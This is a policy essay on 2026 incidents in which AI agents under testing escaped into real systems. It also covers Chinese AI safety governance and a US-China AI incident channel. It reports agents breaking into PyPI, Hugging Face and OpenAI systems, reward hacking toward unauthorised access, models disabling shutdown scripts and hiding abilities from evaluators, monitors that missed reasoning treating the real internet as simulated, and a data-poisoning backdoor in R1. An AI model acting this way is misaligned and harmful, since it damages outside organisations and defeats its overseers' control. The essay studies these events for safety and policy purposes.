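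AISI responded fastest. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the first unauthorised action, and ended every run within an hour. But they relied on general network monitoring, because nobody was watching the test itself.

Better monitoring may not catch everything. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated.

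### Whether anyone could stop them

People or ordinary security systems could stop these agents. PyPI's automatic defences removed the malicious package. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, after many had stopped for reasons the investigators could not establish. OpenAI then shut down the whole family of research models. In its first three cases, Anthropic found no instance of Claude copying itself elsewhere. All these incidents look like "deviation", the mildest degree on the scale Stix and colleagues proposed.

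OpenAI's incident came closest to becoming more serious, because the company's repairs in early July did not keep agents out. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system. OpenAI could still switch the agents off at any point, but for weeks its staff did not realise how urgently they needed to do so.

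The agents acquired credentials and administrator accounts and got help from one another, all of which would be useful to a system seeking lasting power. They appear to have sought these only for the test. One of the main coordinating agents hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to its exercise. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to stop pursuing the attack, though its record ends soon afterwards. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

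That is good evidence about what these agents were doing in July, but much weaker evidence about what similar agents might do. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have caused more serious harm in other circumstances.

### Early warnings or faulty tests

Many security specialists saw familiar mistakes. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor, told Scientific American about the Hugging Face attack: "Was this really running amok? No." According to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), specialists at the Black Hat security conference said that agents had left test environments before, but were surprised that AI companies lacked the controls to detect this as it happened.

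In the tests that led to these incidents, the testers had asked the models to hack and had removed safeguards. Some exercises were impossible to complete. Neither Anthropic nor AISI had told the agents which real systems were off limits. When OpenAI repeated its test with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, the tendency to attack systems outside the exercise in some cases fell more than a hundredfold.

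The frequency of incidents also varied enormously with the set-up. Anthropic's first review found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI, which had given its agents internet access, found one in 12. The two figures do not measure the same thing, but they show that quoting a single rate for "rogue" behaviour makes little sense.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. That is hard to reconcile with the suspicion among some commentators, reported by Out-Law, that the incident was a publicity stunt.

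People who see the incidents as an early warning accept most of these facts. AISI said its own choices were partly responsible, but concluded that harm can now come from capable agents in research settings as well as from deliberate misuse. A faulty test explains how an agent reached the internet, but not why agents kept going after recognising that they had left their task. Impossible exercises are only part of the explanation, because some of AISI's agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed to succeed.

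The hacking tests cannot be the whole explanation either. On May 8 an OpenAI agent working on a spreadsheet during training could not open some files it needed, so it tried to break into an internal service to get online. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for using systems they were not supposed to touch, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the research model's training runs. This is reward hacking, the same problem seen in the robotic arm that only appeared to grasp objects, but here the system can break into other companies' computers.

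The safeguards on public products also provide less protection than they seem to. The research model was never meant for release, and developers have to test new models without safeguards to learn what the models can do. A dangerous system would probably go through this kind of testing first, in China as well as in the United States.

Anthropic has some evidence that training can help. In a simulation of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might take such actions less often on the real internet. They might also take them more often, since Mythos 5 had written the same thing while it was attacking real systems.

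## Whether Chinese officials and laboratories take the danger seriously

American models carried out nearly all the known break-ins of 2026, so those incidents do not support the common American assumption that a Chinese laboratory is more likely to lose control of its AI. Testing that assumption requires evidence about how carefully Chinese developers work and whether the officials who supervise them see the danger.

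### Official warnings since 2024

Chinese officials first described a loss of control in an AI safety framework in September 2024. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) came from TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The committee warned that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and attempt "to seize control from humans". It listed this risk last, under ethics, after discrimination and upheaval in the social order.

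A second version, in September 2025, described the scenario in more detail. AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence and then gather resources and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The committee also added "preventing loss of control" to its governing principles. Sheehan and Singer explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) that the committee wanted people to make the final decision at critical stages and suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance.

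In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued joint guidelines on AI agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and call for developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and block an agent's improper behaviour, and to recover from it. They also call for users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In July President Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

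TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on September 14, two days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown. In the preface, the committee writes that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development by improving itself, and that people should watch whether this outruns their control. A boxed passage describes models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke into real outside systems to improve their test scores. The last of these fits what OpenAI's agents did in July, although the committee names no company. Two years earlier, the committee had treated the whole subject as a future possibility.

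### Which of these texts are binding

None of the three frameworks has the force of law. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law professor, said in an interview that the latest version is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. Xi's statement carries great political weight but gives developers no specific duty. The May guidelines come closest to a rule. The Straits Times reports that they "require" developers to act, but mentions no penalties.

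China also created no new legal requirements when it added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the research organisation Concordia AI. Official guidelines on AI emergencies, from about the same time, mention frontier risks only briefly. In August 2026 a foreign ministry official said China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation.

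Voluntary guidance can quickly become binding in China. Four months after the first framework, the standards committee drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and some of these were in force by October 2025. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States does. However, the standards they cite as already in force deal with labelling AI-generated content, which has little to do with keeping a system under control.

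China's binding AI rules mostly concern the content that models produce for the public. Under measures from 2022 and 2023, AI systems must "reflect socialist core values" and refuse to produce content that "subverts state power". Remler writes that developers must also register public-facing products and pass a security assessment before deployment. Beijing could add tests for loss of control to that assessment without building a new regulatory system. But tests before deployment would not prevent an accident like OpenAI's, which happened during internal testing.

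Regulators would also need people who can run the tests. After the third framework was released, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said that China still lacked regular professional testing of safety guardrails, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website, 央广网. A year earlier, Sheehan and Singer had judged that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one.

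### How the laboratories compare

The leading American developers publish policies that commit them to testing their models for dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, set levels of capability that call for extra safeguards, and covered "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Chinese developers have published much less:

- **DeepSeek** had no such policy when Jack Clark testified to Congress in June 2025. It reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results, according to Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank.
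- **Zhipu** was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers made at a summit in Seoul in 2024.
- **Alibaba** appears in the acknowledgements of the 2025 framework. Its staff therefore know the official guidance, which is not proof that they follow it.
- **Moonshot** is easiest to judge from outside tests. But the British and American government tests of its Kimi K3 model measured hacking ability, which indicates how much damage a runaway copy could do, not how likely one is.

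*AI Safety in China #19* reported in early 2025 that 17 Chinese companies had also endorsed a set of domestic safety commitments. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has gone further, with a risk framework that uses "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities, but it is not among the seven developers that Remler considers China's leaders.

Lee has a plausible explanation for the commercial laboratories' record. A Chinese developer that lets its model produce politically sensitive content can put its business at risk, so it worries about that before it worries about a distant catastrophe. Anthropic's 2025 tests of DeepSeek's models fit this account. Clark told Congress that the main sign of intervention in the models was an effort to make them conform to Communist Party doctrine.

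The same tests' results on biological weapons measured only safeguards against misuse, covered a single company, and came from models that are now well out of date. More recent comparisons also mainly concern misuse. Remler reported in June 2026 that R1 refused harmful questions about hacking less than half as often as GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.5. He also found that agents built on DeepSeek's models follow malicious instructions more readily. This comes closer to loss of control, because an agent that obeys an intruder has stopped obeying its operator, though a person is still choosing the goal.

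In 2025, a Western researcher exposed another weakness by planting manipulated text in public code repositories. DeepSeek collected the text as training data, and the resulting R1 model had a hidden trigger that let the researcher bypass its safeguards. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) reports that the operation cost almost nothing. It also cites research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant such a trigger in a model with 13 billion parameters, and warns that Chinese agents could do the same to American developers. The R1 episode shows that DeepSeek had poor control over its training data, but not that American companies have solved the problem.

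Chinese laboratories disclose less about their safety work than American ones, and the Chinese models that outsiders have tested have weaker protection against misuse. This is a narrower claim than the usual American one, and none of these comparisons shows that Chinese systems are more inclined than American ones to act against their operators. A published safety policy does not prove that a laboratory can control its models either, since OpenAI and Anthropic both had one when their models attacked real organisations.

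Being behind may even help Chinese laboratories, because if they reach each level of ability some months after their American rivals, they can learn from the Americans' accidents. This requires the Americans to publish reports of those accidents and the Chinese laboratories to act on them. The box in the third framework suggests that Chinese standards experts, at least, are reading what the Americans publish.

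### Models that nobody can recall

Chinese developers tend to release their best models for anyone to download, which makes the consequences of a mistake harder to undo. The developer cannot switch off every copy the way OpenAI switched off its research models.

Open release also makes it easier for an agent to set up an independent copy of itself, because it can download the model's parameters from a public website instead of having to steal them. It still has to find a computer powerful enough to run them. If someone discovers a dangerous tendency after release, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

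Chinese officials acknowledge in TC260's third framework that users may remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that nobody can repair every copy. The second framework had proposed stronger assessment of flaws that spread from open models, a remedy that Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. The number of models adds to the difficulty. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China, although only a few developers are near the frontier.

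Openness also has safety benefits. After the July attack, Hugging Face used Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse what OpenAI's agents had done, because more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. Chinese developers argue that security teams can inspect and adapt open models for defence. Their case is strongest while the models are too weak to cause a disaster by themselves, because being able to study a model that could cause one would do little to make up for being unable to switch it off.

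### Sincere concern or a way to gain advantage

Remler, who doubts Beijing's sincerity, points out that the 2025 framework lists "challenges to existing social order" among its safety risks. He argues that Chinese AI governance exists to reinforce party authority. Other American sceptics suspect that Beijing talks about the danger to slow the United States down or to get the chip controls lifted. The evidence is stronger for some of these accusations than for others.

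Beijing does not seem to be using fear of AI to slow American companies, since it rejected a slowdown that the head of a leading American company proposed in September 2026. The foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and the Global Times, a state newspaper, attacked it as a "Cold War" tactic. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

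That response does not prove indifference to the danger either. Amodei also wanted tighter chip controls, so a Chinese government that feared a loss of control could still refuse to endorse a plan designed to keep China behind.

The suspicion about chips has more evidence behind it. In 2024 TC260 listed export restrictions as an AI safety risk because they could cut off supplies of chips, software and tools, and it listed them again in 2026. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan 2026) quotes a Chinese account in which Xi told President Trump at the White House on September 24 that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", and called for human control of AI in the same remarks. But officials can object to the restrictions and also sincerely believe that AI needs human control. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, as Lee notes,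 so a Chinese list of AI risks can include a foreign embargo without being deceptive.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, defined AI risk broadly in an essay published on September 13. He named six kinds, including threats to the political regime (Rao, 2026, in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). He began with hostile forces using fake video and automated accounts to stir up unrest. He also warned that advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. That fear is reasonable, given the security flaws that Mythos Preview had found that spring, but a hostile government could do such damage by using the models as intended, without anyone losing control of them. Chen proposed stronger party leadership, closer monitoring and more Chinese technology,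 but did not propose slowing AI development.

Chinese officials have directed most of their warnings at other Chinese people, which is the best evidence that they are sincere. They released the 2025 framework at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than waiting for the United Nations General Assembly the following week, and the first version had already led to Chinese technical standards. Sheehan and Singer conclude from this that the framework probably reflects what Chinese policymakers think. They also observe that an AI system beyond human control would be beyond the party's control, which gives an authoritarian government a selfish reason to worry. China launched a network of institutions in 2025 as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the network's experts appeared genuinely concerned about catastrophic risk.

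The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, ranked loss of control as a "medium-low priority" because it would be very severe but was unlikely soon, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. The low ranking suggests that the think tank was not just trying to impress foreigners. Meanwhile, the government wants adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The officials responsible for those targets have much more power than the small group of Chinese experts on frontier risk.

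Most likely, then, many Chinese officials believe in the danger, consider it less pressing than political stability and growth, and are happy to use it as an argument against American chip policy. Beijing could remove some of the doubt by holding back a leading Chinese model that failed a loss-of-control test. This would be stronger evidence than a statement about human control because Beijing would have to give up something to do it.

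### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

Several Chinese companies say they are trying to build AGI or something beyond it. According to Remler, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, presents the company as a pure research laboratory dedicated to AGI, and Moonshot and Zhipu have a similar vision. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to reach superintelligence. Remler considers the claim that Chinese developers care only about applications a caricature.

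The Chinese government's latest five-year plan puts AI first among "frontier technologies", but its most specific targets are for how widely people use AI. Lee describes the main argument inside China as one between control and speed, where speed means adoption as well as better models. She also finds little sign in public military doctrine that the armed forces want restraint.

Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told Congress in April 2026 that China was a "fast-following adversary" that hoped to overtake the United States by 2030 but lacked the capital, talent and chips to do so. He argued that Chinese models stay a few months behind American ones because their makers train them on the American models' outputs. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges of this kind, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. China calls American accusations of AI theft "groundless".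 A steady gap could also have innocent causes, such as engineers in both countries reading the same published research. But if Mahmood is even partly right, Chinese developers depend on others to reach each new level first, which would make it harder for them to take the lead.

The public evidence points to ambitious companies and a state that wants to catch up and spread AI through its economy. It does not show a government programme to reach superintelligence before the United States. A secret programme is possible, though China's shortage of chips would make it difficult. The danger of an accident, however, may not depend much on whether China is racing or following closely. If American companies learn how to build a system that nobody can control, a Chinese developer a few months behind could build one too.

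## How far rivals can cooperate on catastrophic AI risk

If Chinese developers can build whatever American companies learned to build a few months earlier, the United States has a reason to keep them behind and a reason to help them avoid accidents. Mark Beall, a co-author of the Gladstone report, has urged Congress to pursue both aims. They can conflict, because some kinds of help would shorten the American lead, and some promises would be worthless if China broke them in secret. Cooperation with a rival on a catastrophic risk makes sense when:

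- both countries would lose from the accident, so each has its own reason to prevent it
- the help adds little to the rival's capability
- each side can see the other cheating, or cheating does little harm

The argument that rivals share a vulnerability shows, at most, that both countries would lose if AI escaped human control. Whether one country can safely help the other, and whether cheating matters, depend on the specific form of cooperation.

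### What Washington and Moscow agreed

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent accidental nuclear war while preparing to fight each other. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, the "hotline", which carried text by cable, with a radio circuit as backup.

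The memorandum required each government only to keep its end working and get messages to its leader promptly. Neither government had to send any messages. Operators encrypted messages with commercially available machines and single-use random tapes, so neither side had to reveal its secret codes. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, President Johnson used the line to explain that American aircraft were flying to the aid of a damaged American ship and not joining the fighting.

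In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about nuclear accidents that could start a war and about unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems. The agreement, which did not provide for inspectors, also required each side to give notice of missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

Both sides could accept reporting accidents because a country whose missile went off by accident would badly want its enemy to believe that it was unintended. The reports also revealed little, since each side already knew that the other had thousands of warheads. Neither agreement limited either side's weapons, and the Soviet stockpile roughly tripled between 1963 and 1971.

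Moscow's later record on reporting accidents was uneven. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, Soviet officials said nothing in public for two days, until monitors in Sweden had detected the radiation. The 1971 agreement covered weapons, not reactors. In October 1986, an explosion near Bermuda crippled a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles, and Moscow told Washington within about a day.

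### From Bletchley to Beijing

China and the United States have agreed in writing that AI systems could be hard to control. In November 2023, both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement from a summit in Britain that lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks of frontier AI. Later that month, Presidents Biden and Xi met in California and agreed to hold government talks on AI.

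American and Chinese officials met once to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and they issued no joint statement. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written summaries of the meeting.

Scientists went further in March 2024, when a group of Western and Chinese researchers meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Their statement was not binding on either government.

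When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman cited in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said that Chinese officials had at first dismissed Anthropic's Mythos model as American hype. They then began to worry that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. In her view, this gave Beijing a real incentive to support rules on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication.

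That fear is mostly about what Americans might do with AI, but it can still lead to a communication channel that would be useful after a loss of control. A government under attack from an unknown AI agent would want to know whether anyone had sent it.

### What both governments wrote down in September

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side in the talks that followed. Before the talks began, he told Axios that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" and expected to cover both open-weight and closed models (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). On September 20 he met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. "We want a shared vision of common goals and common threats", he said, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). He added that it was very important for the two leading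 AI powers to become more transparent to each other.

The Chinese account of that meeting did not address the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). By the end of Xi's visit to Washington, five days later, China had accepted a version of it. The two governments published separate texts with nearly the same content, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due no later than November, and agreed to establish a bilateral channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

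The White House wrote of "SI incidents" and said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's English text used "AI" throughout. The difference probably doesn't affect what the channel covers, because the White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

Neither government published a definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which events would be serious enough to count as one, or what each side would tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not drift towards "global governance".

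### What only one side has said

The main public evidence that the talks dealt with loss of control is Bessent's account. In an Axios interview published on October 3, he said they had covered uncontrolled AI agents, as well as terrorists or criminals using AI for cyber or biological attacks. He thought the Chinese had not realised how powerful their open-weight models were. He said they changed their minds partly because the Chinese model Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic (Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). Bessent also said he still planned to propose a notification process, although the two governments had announced the channel a week earlier. He may have given the interview before the summit, or meant that he would propose the working details.

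On November 10 Bessent said in New York that he expected the US and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, and he described the channel between them as direct, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

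Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A missile battery that shoots down a single drone without human involvement would violate the broad version but probably not the narrow one.

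Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. By November 28, neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump had said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Xi had used almost the same words in July, so they are not evidence of a new Chinese concession.

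The two countries have put less in writing than their public statements suggest: a general warning from 2023, the nuclear statement of 2024, and a dialogue and a channel agreed in 2026. None of these obliges either country to restrict its AI developers.

### Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons

The nuclear statement was the easiest promise to make. An AI system that launched a nuclear weapon by mistake would be a disaster for both countries, and promising to prevent that gives a rival no technology. The United States had already committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a person involved in every action critical to a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons, so its promise to China required no change in US policy.

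Cheating on a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches would be very hard to detect and could do enormous harm. Inspectors can't look inside another country's nuclear command system, and software that requires human approval one day might not the next. The promise holds mainly because leaders want to make the launch decision themselves. That motive is weakest when leaders expect to be killed in a surprise attack, which is why the Soviet Union built its "dead hand" system.

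The words "human control" also allow a great deal of automation. An officer who has five minutes to approve a recommendation from an AI warning system may have little basis for rejecting it. The two governments could strengthen the statement without inspections by telling each other which tasks they will not automate, including assessing incoming attacks. Even then, the statement would cover only one way an AI accident could become a catastrophe, since a system that escaped from a laboratory could do damage without nuclear weapons.

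### Reporting an incident

A channel for communicating about AI incidents is the form of cooperation most like the Cold War agreements. The players in RAND's exercise could not tell a Chinese attack from a runaway agent, and they wanted to respond to the two in opposite ways. They could have learned which it was from an early, credible message from Beijing. But the terms published in September lack most of the 1971 agreement's specifics.

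| | 1971 nuclear agreement | 2026 AI channel, as published |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off a report | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained event that could involve a detonation and risk nuclear war | An "incident", with no definition |
| Who has to stop the danger | The country whose weapon it is | Nothing published |
| How messages travel | Mainly the hotline | A bilateral channel, with no technical details |

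It is hard to define which AI incidents the two governments should report to each other. According to Stanciuc, the American proposal was to report events serious enough to count as national security matters. That threshold could exclude every incident of 2026, since all of them appear to fall in the mildest category on the scale by Stix and colleagues. It could also delay a report until an agent had spread too far to stop. Under a lower threshold, such as any agent leaving its test environment and entering someone else's system, the United States would have had several incidents to report to China that summer.

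Each report would have revealed something about American capability. A rival told that an agent has broken into a company's live systems learns that such a model exists, roughly what it can do and that its developer's monitoring failed. This is the biggest difference from 1971, when an accident with a warhead revealed little about the rest of the arsenal. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, news of a rival's progress can also make a race more dangerous. The two sides could reveal less by leaving out how they trained the agent and reporting only what a defender needs: which machines are affected, which software flaws the agent used and how to recognise its copies.

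OpenAI and Anthropic published far more than that about their own incidents, so they have not always put secrecy first. A government might be more reluctant to disclose an incident, particularly if the agent came from a military laboratory.

Governments can also report only the incidents they know about, and OpenAI took days to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An agent that can copy itself across the world in a few hours would have spread long before the 15-day deadline. A hotline between Washington and Beijing would therefore need equally fast reporting from laboratories to their governments.

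Open-weight models create a further gap in reporting. In 1971 it was clear which country owned a warhead. But if a copy of a Chinese model ran out of control on a rented server in Brazil, its developer in Beijing might not know, and the published terms do not make any government responsible for reporting it.

A government could also attack a rival with AI agents and then use the channel to claim the attack was an accident. The best proof of an accident would be practical help in stopping the agents, such as technical details that a real attacker would not want to give up. The 1971 agreement dealt with this problem by requiring the owner of a weapon to make every effort to make it harmless. Adding a similar duty to the AI channel would be valuable.

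A failure to report, on the other hand, does fairly little harm. If China does not report an accident, the United States is roughly where it would have been without a channel, as long as American officials do not assume that silence means nothing has gone wrong. The two countries could therefore agree on a channel without inspections. This makes incident reporting a reasonable measure between rivals even when its terms are vague, though it will not be of much use until someone defines them.

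### Sharing safety methods

Teaching a rival to control its AI could make an accident less likely, but it could also make the rival's AI more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began partly as research into making AI do what people want. It then helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. Control methods could also have military uses, since an army would prefer a drone that reliably follows orders.

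*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) examines four risks of such cooperation. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities, help a rival more than it helps oneself, expose sensitive information, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. The paper concludes that rivals may be able to cooperate on ways to verify agreements and on common procedures for developing and testing AI safely. Such a procedure can describe when to stop a test or whom to call without revealing how to build the model.

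A simple comparison can help with the harder cases. Suppose that sharing a method reduces the probability of a Chinese loss of control by *r*, and that such an event would do the United States harm *D*. The method also speeds up Chinese developers by *m* months, and each month of lead is worth *V* to the United States. Sharing is worthwhile if

*r* × *D* > *m* × *V*

Suppose, for illustration, that *r* is four percentage points, *D* is 100 and *V* is 1. The safety benefit is then 4, so the United States should share a method that speeds up China by half a month, but not one that speeds it up by six months. If *D* is only 10, the benefit falls to 0.4, and even a half-month speedup outweighs it. Two officials can therefore agree about what a method does but disagree about sharing it, because one is more afraid of an accident and the other is more afraid of losing the lead.

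The United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are safety devices for nuclear weapons. When China asked for help with these devices in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it feared that China would learn too much about the design of American weapons.

The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects could also be safe or risky, depending on what is shared. Rivals can safely share a rule that a model must pass certain tests before release. A detailed set of hacking exercises is less safe to share, because a developer can train a model on it to improve the model's hacking. Test results for an unreleased model would be even more sensitive.

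Paul Triolo suggests in DigiChina that Washington consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of AI, so that both countries could strengthen critical infrastructure. The idea is attractive when Chinese and American networks run the same software. But a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, and an intelligence agency may prefer to keep a flaw open in a rival's systems.

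Nobody could easily confirm that a Chinese laboratory was using an American safety method. That matters less than it would for a treaty, because the United States would not have given up anything in return for a promise to use the method. The main danger is what the method reveals, and officials can judge that before they share it.

### Verified limits on training

An agreement to limit the training of the most powerful models would do the most to prevent an accident but would be the hardest to keep. Both countries would lose if someone built a system that nobody could control. But a country that believed it could control its own system might gain a great deal by training in secret while its rival waited. Unlike a missed incident report, this kind of cheating could leave the honest side much worse off than if it had never signed.

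The limit would therefore need inspections that work between enemies. Yonadav Shavit described one approach in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a Google DeepMind language model:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the model parameters it is working on.
2. The developer gives inspectors an account of how it trained the model, including the data and the program.
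3. Inspectors repeat short stretches of the training to check that the account really produces the saved parameters.
4. Governments track who owns the chips, so that inspectors can choose some at random and developers cannot keep a large secret stock.

Random checks can be surprisingly effective. If a forbidden project uses a fraction *f* of a country's chips and inspectors examine *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

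1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*

If a project uses 1% of the chips, inspectors who check 300 have a 95% chance of detecting it. If it uses only 0.1%, the chance drops to 26%, and inspectors would have to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance. More efficient training would therefore make a dangerous project harder to find. The formula also assumes that every chip, including smuggled ones, is on the inspectors' list.

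*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six methods of verification and proposes using several at once, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. The methods include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to chips, and methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think that governments could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but that much of the technology still has to be built or tested against a determined opponent. Whistleblowers would be much less dependable in China, where reporting a state secret to foreigners can lead to a very long prison sentence.

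Inspections would also have to protect both countries' military and commercial secrets. Engineers are working on devices that would confirm that a training run had stayed within the rules without revealing anything else about it. Both countries would have to trust the devices, so it would make sense to develop them together. Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification research may be a suitable area for rivals to cooperate, and the two countries could begin that work long before they were ready to accept a limit.

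The United States and the Soviet Union were slow to cooperate on nuclear weapons during the Cold War. They set up a hotline in 1963 and limited some of their missiles in 1972, relying largely on satellites to count them, but did not agree to regular inspections at each other's missile sites until 1987. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show what its chips are computing. If AI is advancing as quickly as its developers say, governments do not have 24 years to agree on inspections.

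### Where competition limits the talks

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the New York negotiations did not cover controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Stanciuc. Beijing had wanted to discuss these controls more than any other subject. Leaving them out probably made it easier to agree on the incident channel, because neither side had to settle the argument over chips first. It also meant that the United States had nothing large to offer in return for Chinese commitments beyond the channel.

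In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chips and rented computing power. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders parted without resolving their disagreements over AI chips and export controls. Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement on military decisions, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

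He has a point about the measures the two countries have discussed so far. A country can report a runaway agent or keep people in charge of its missiles without selling its rival any chips. The Soviet Union and the United States took similar measures during a far more hostile competition. The conflict becomes serious when cooperation requires a country to slow down. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. By then, China had rejected a slowdown proposed by an American company.

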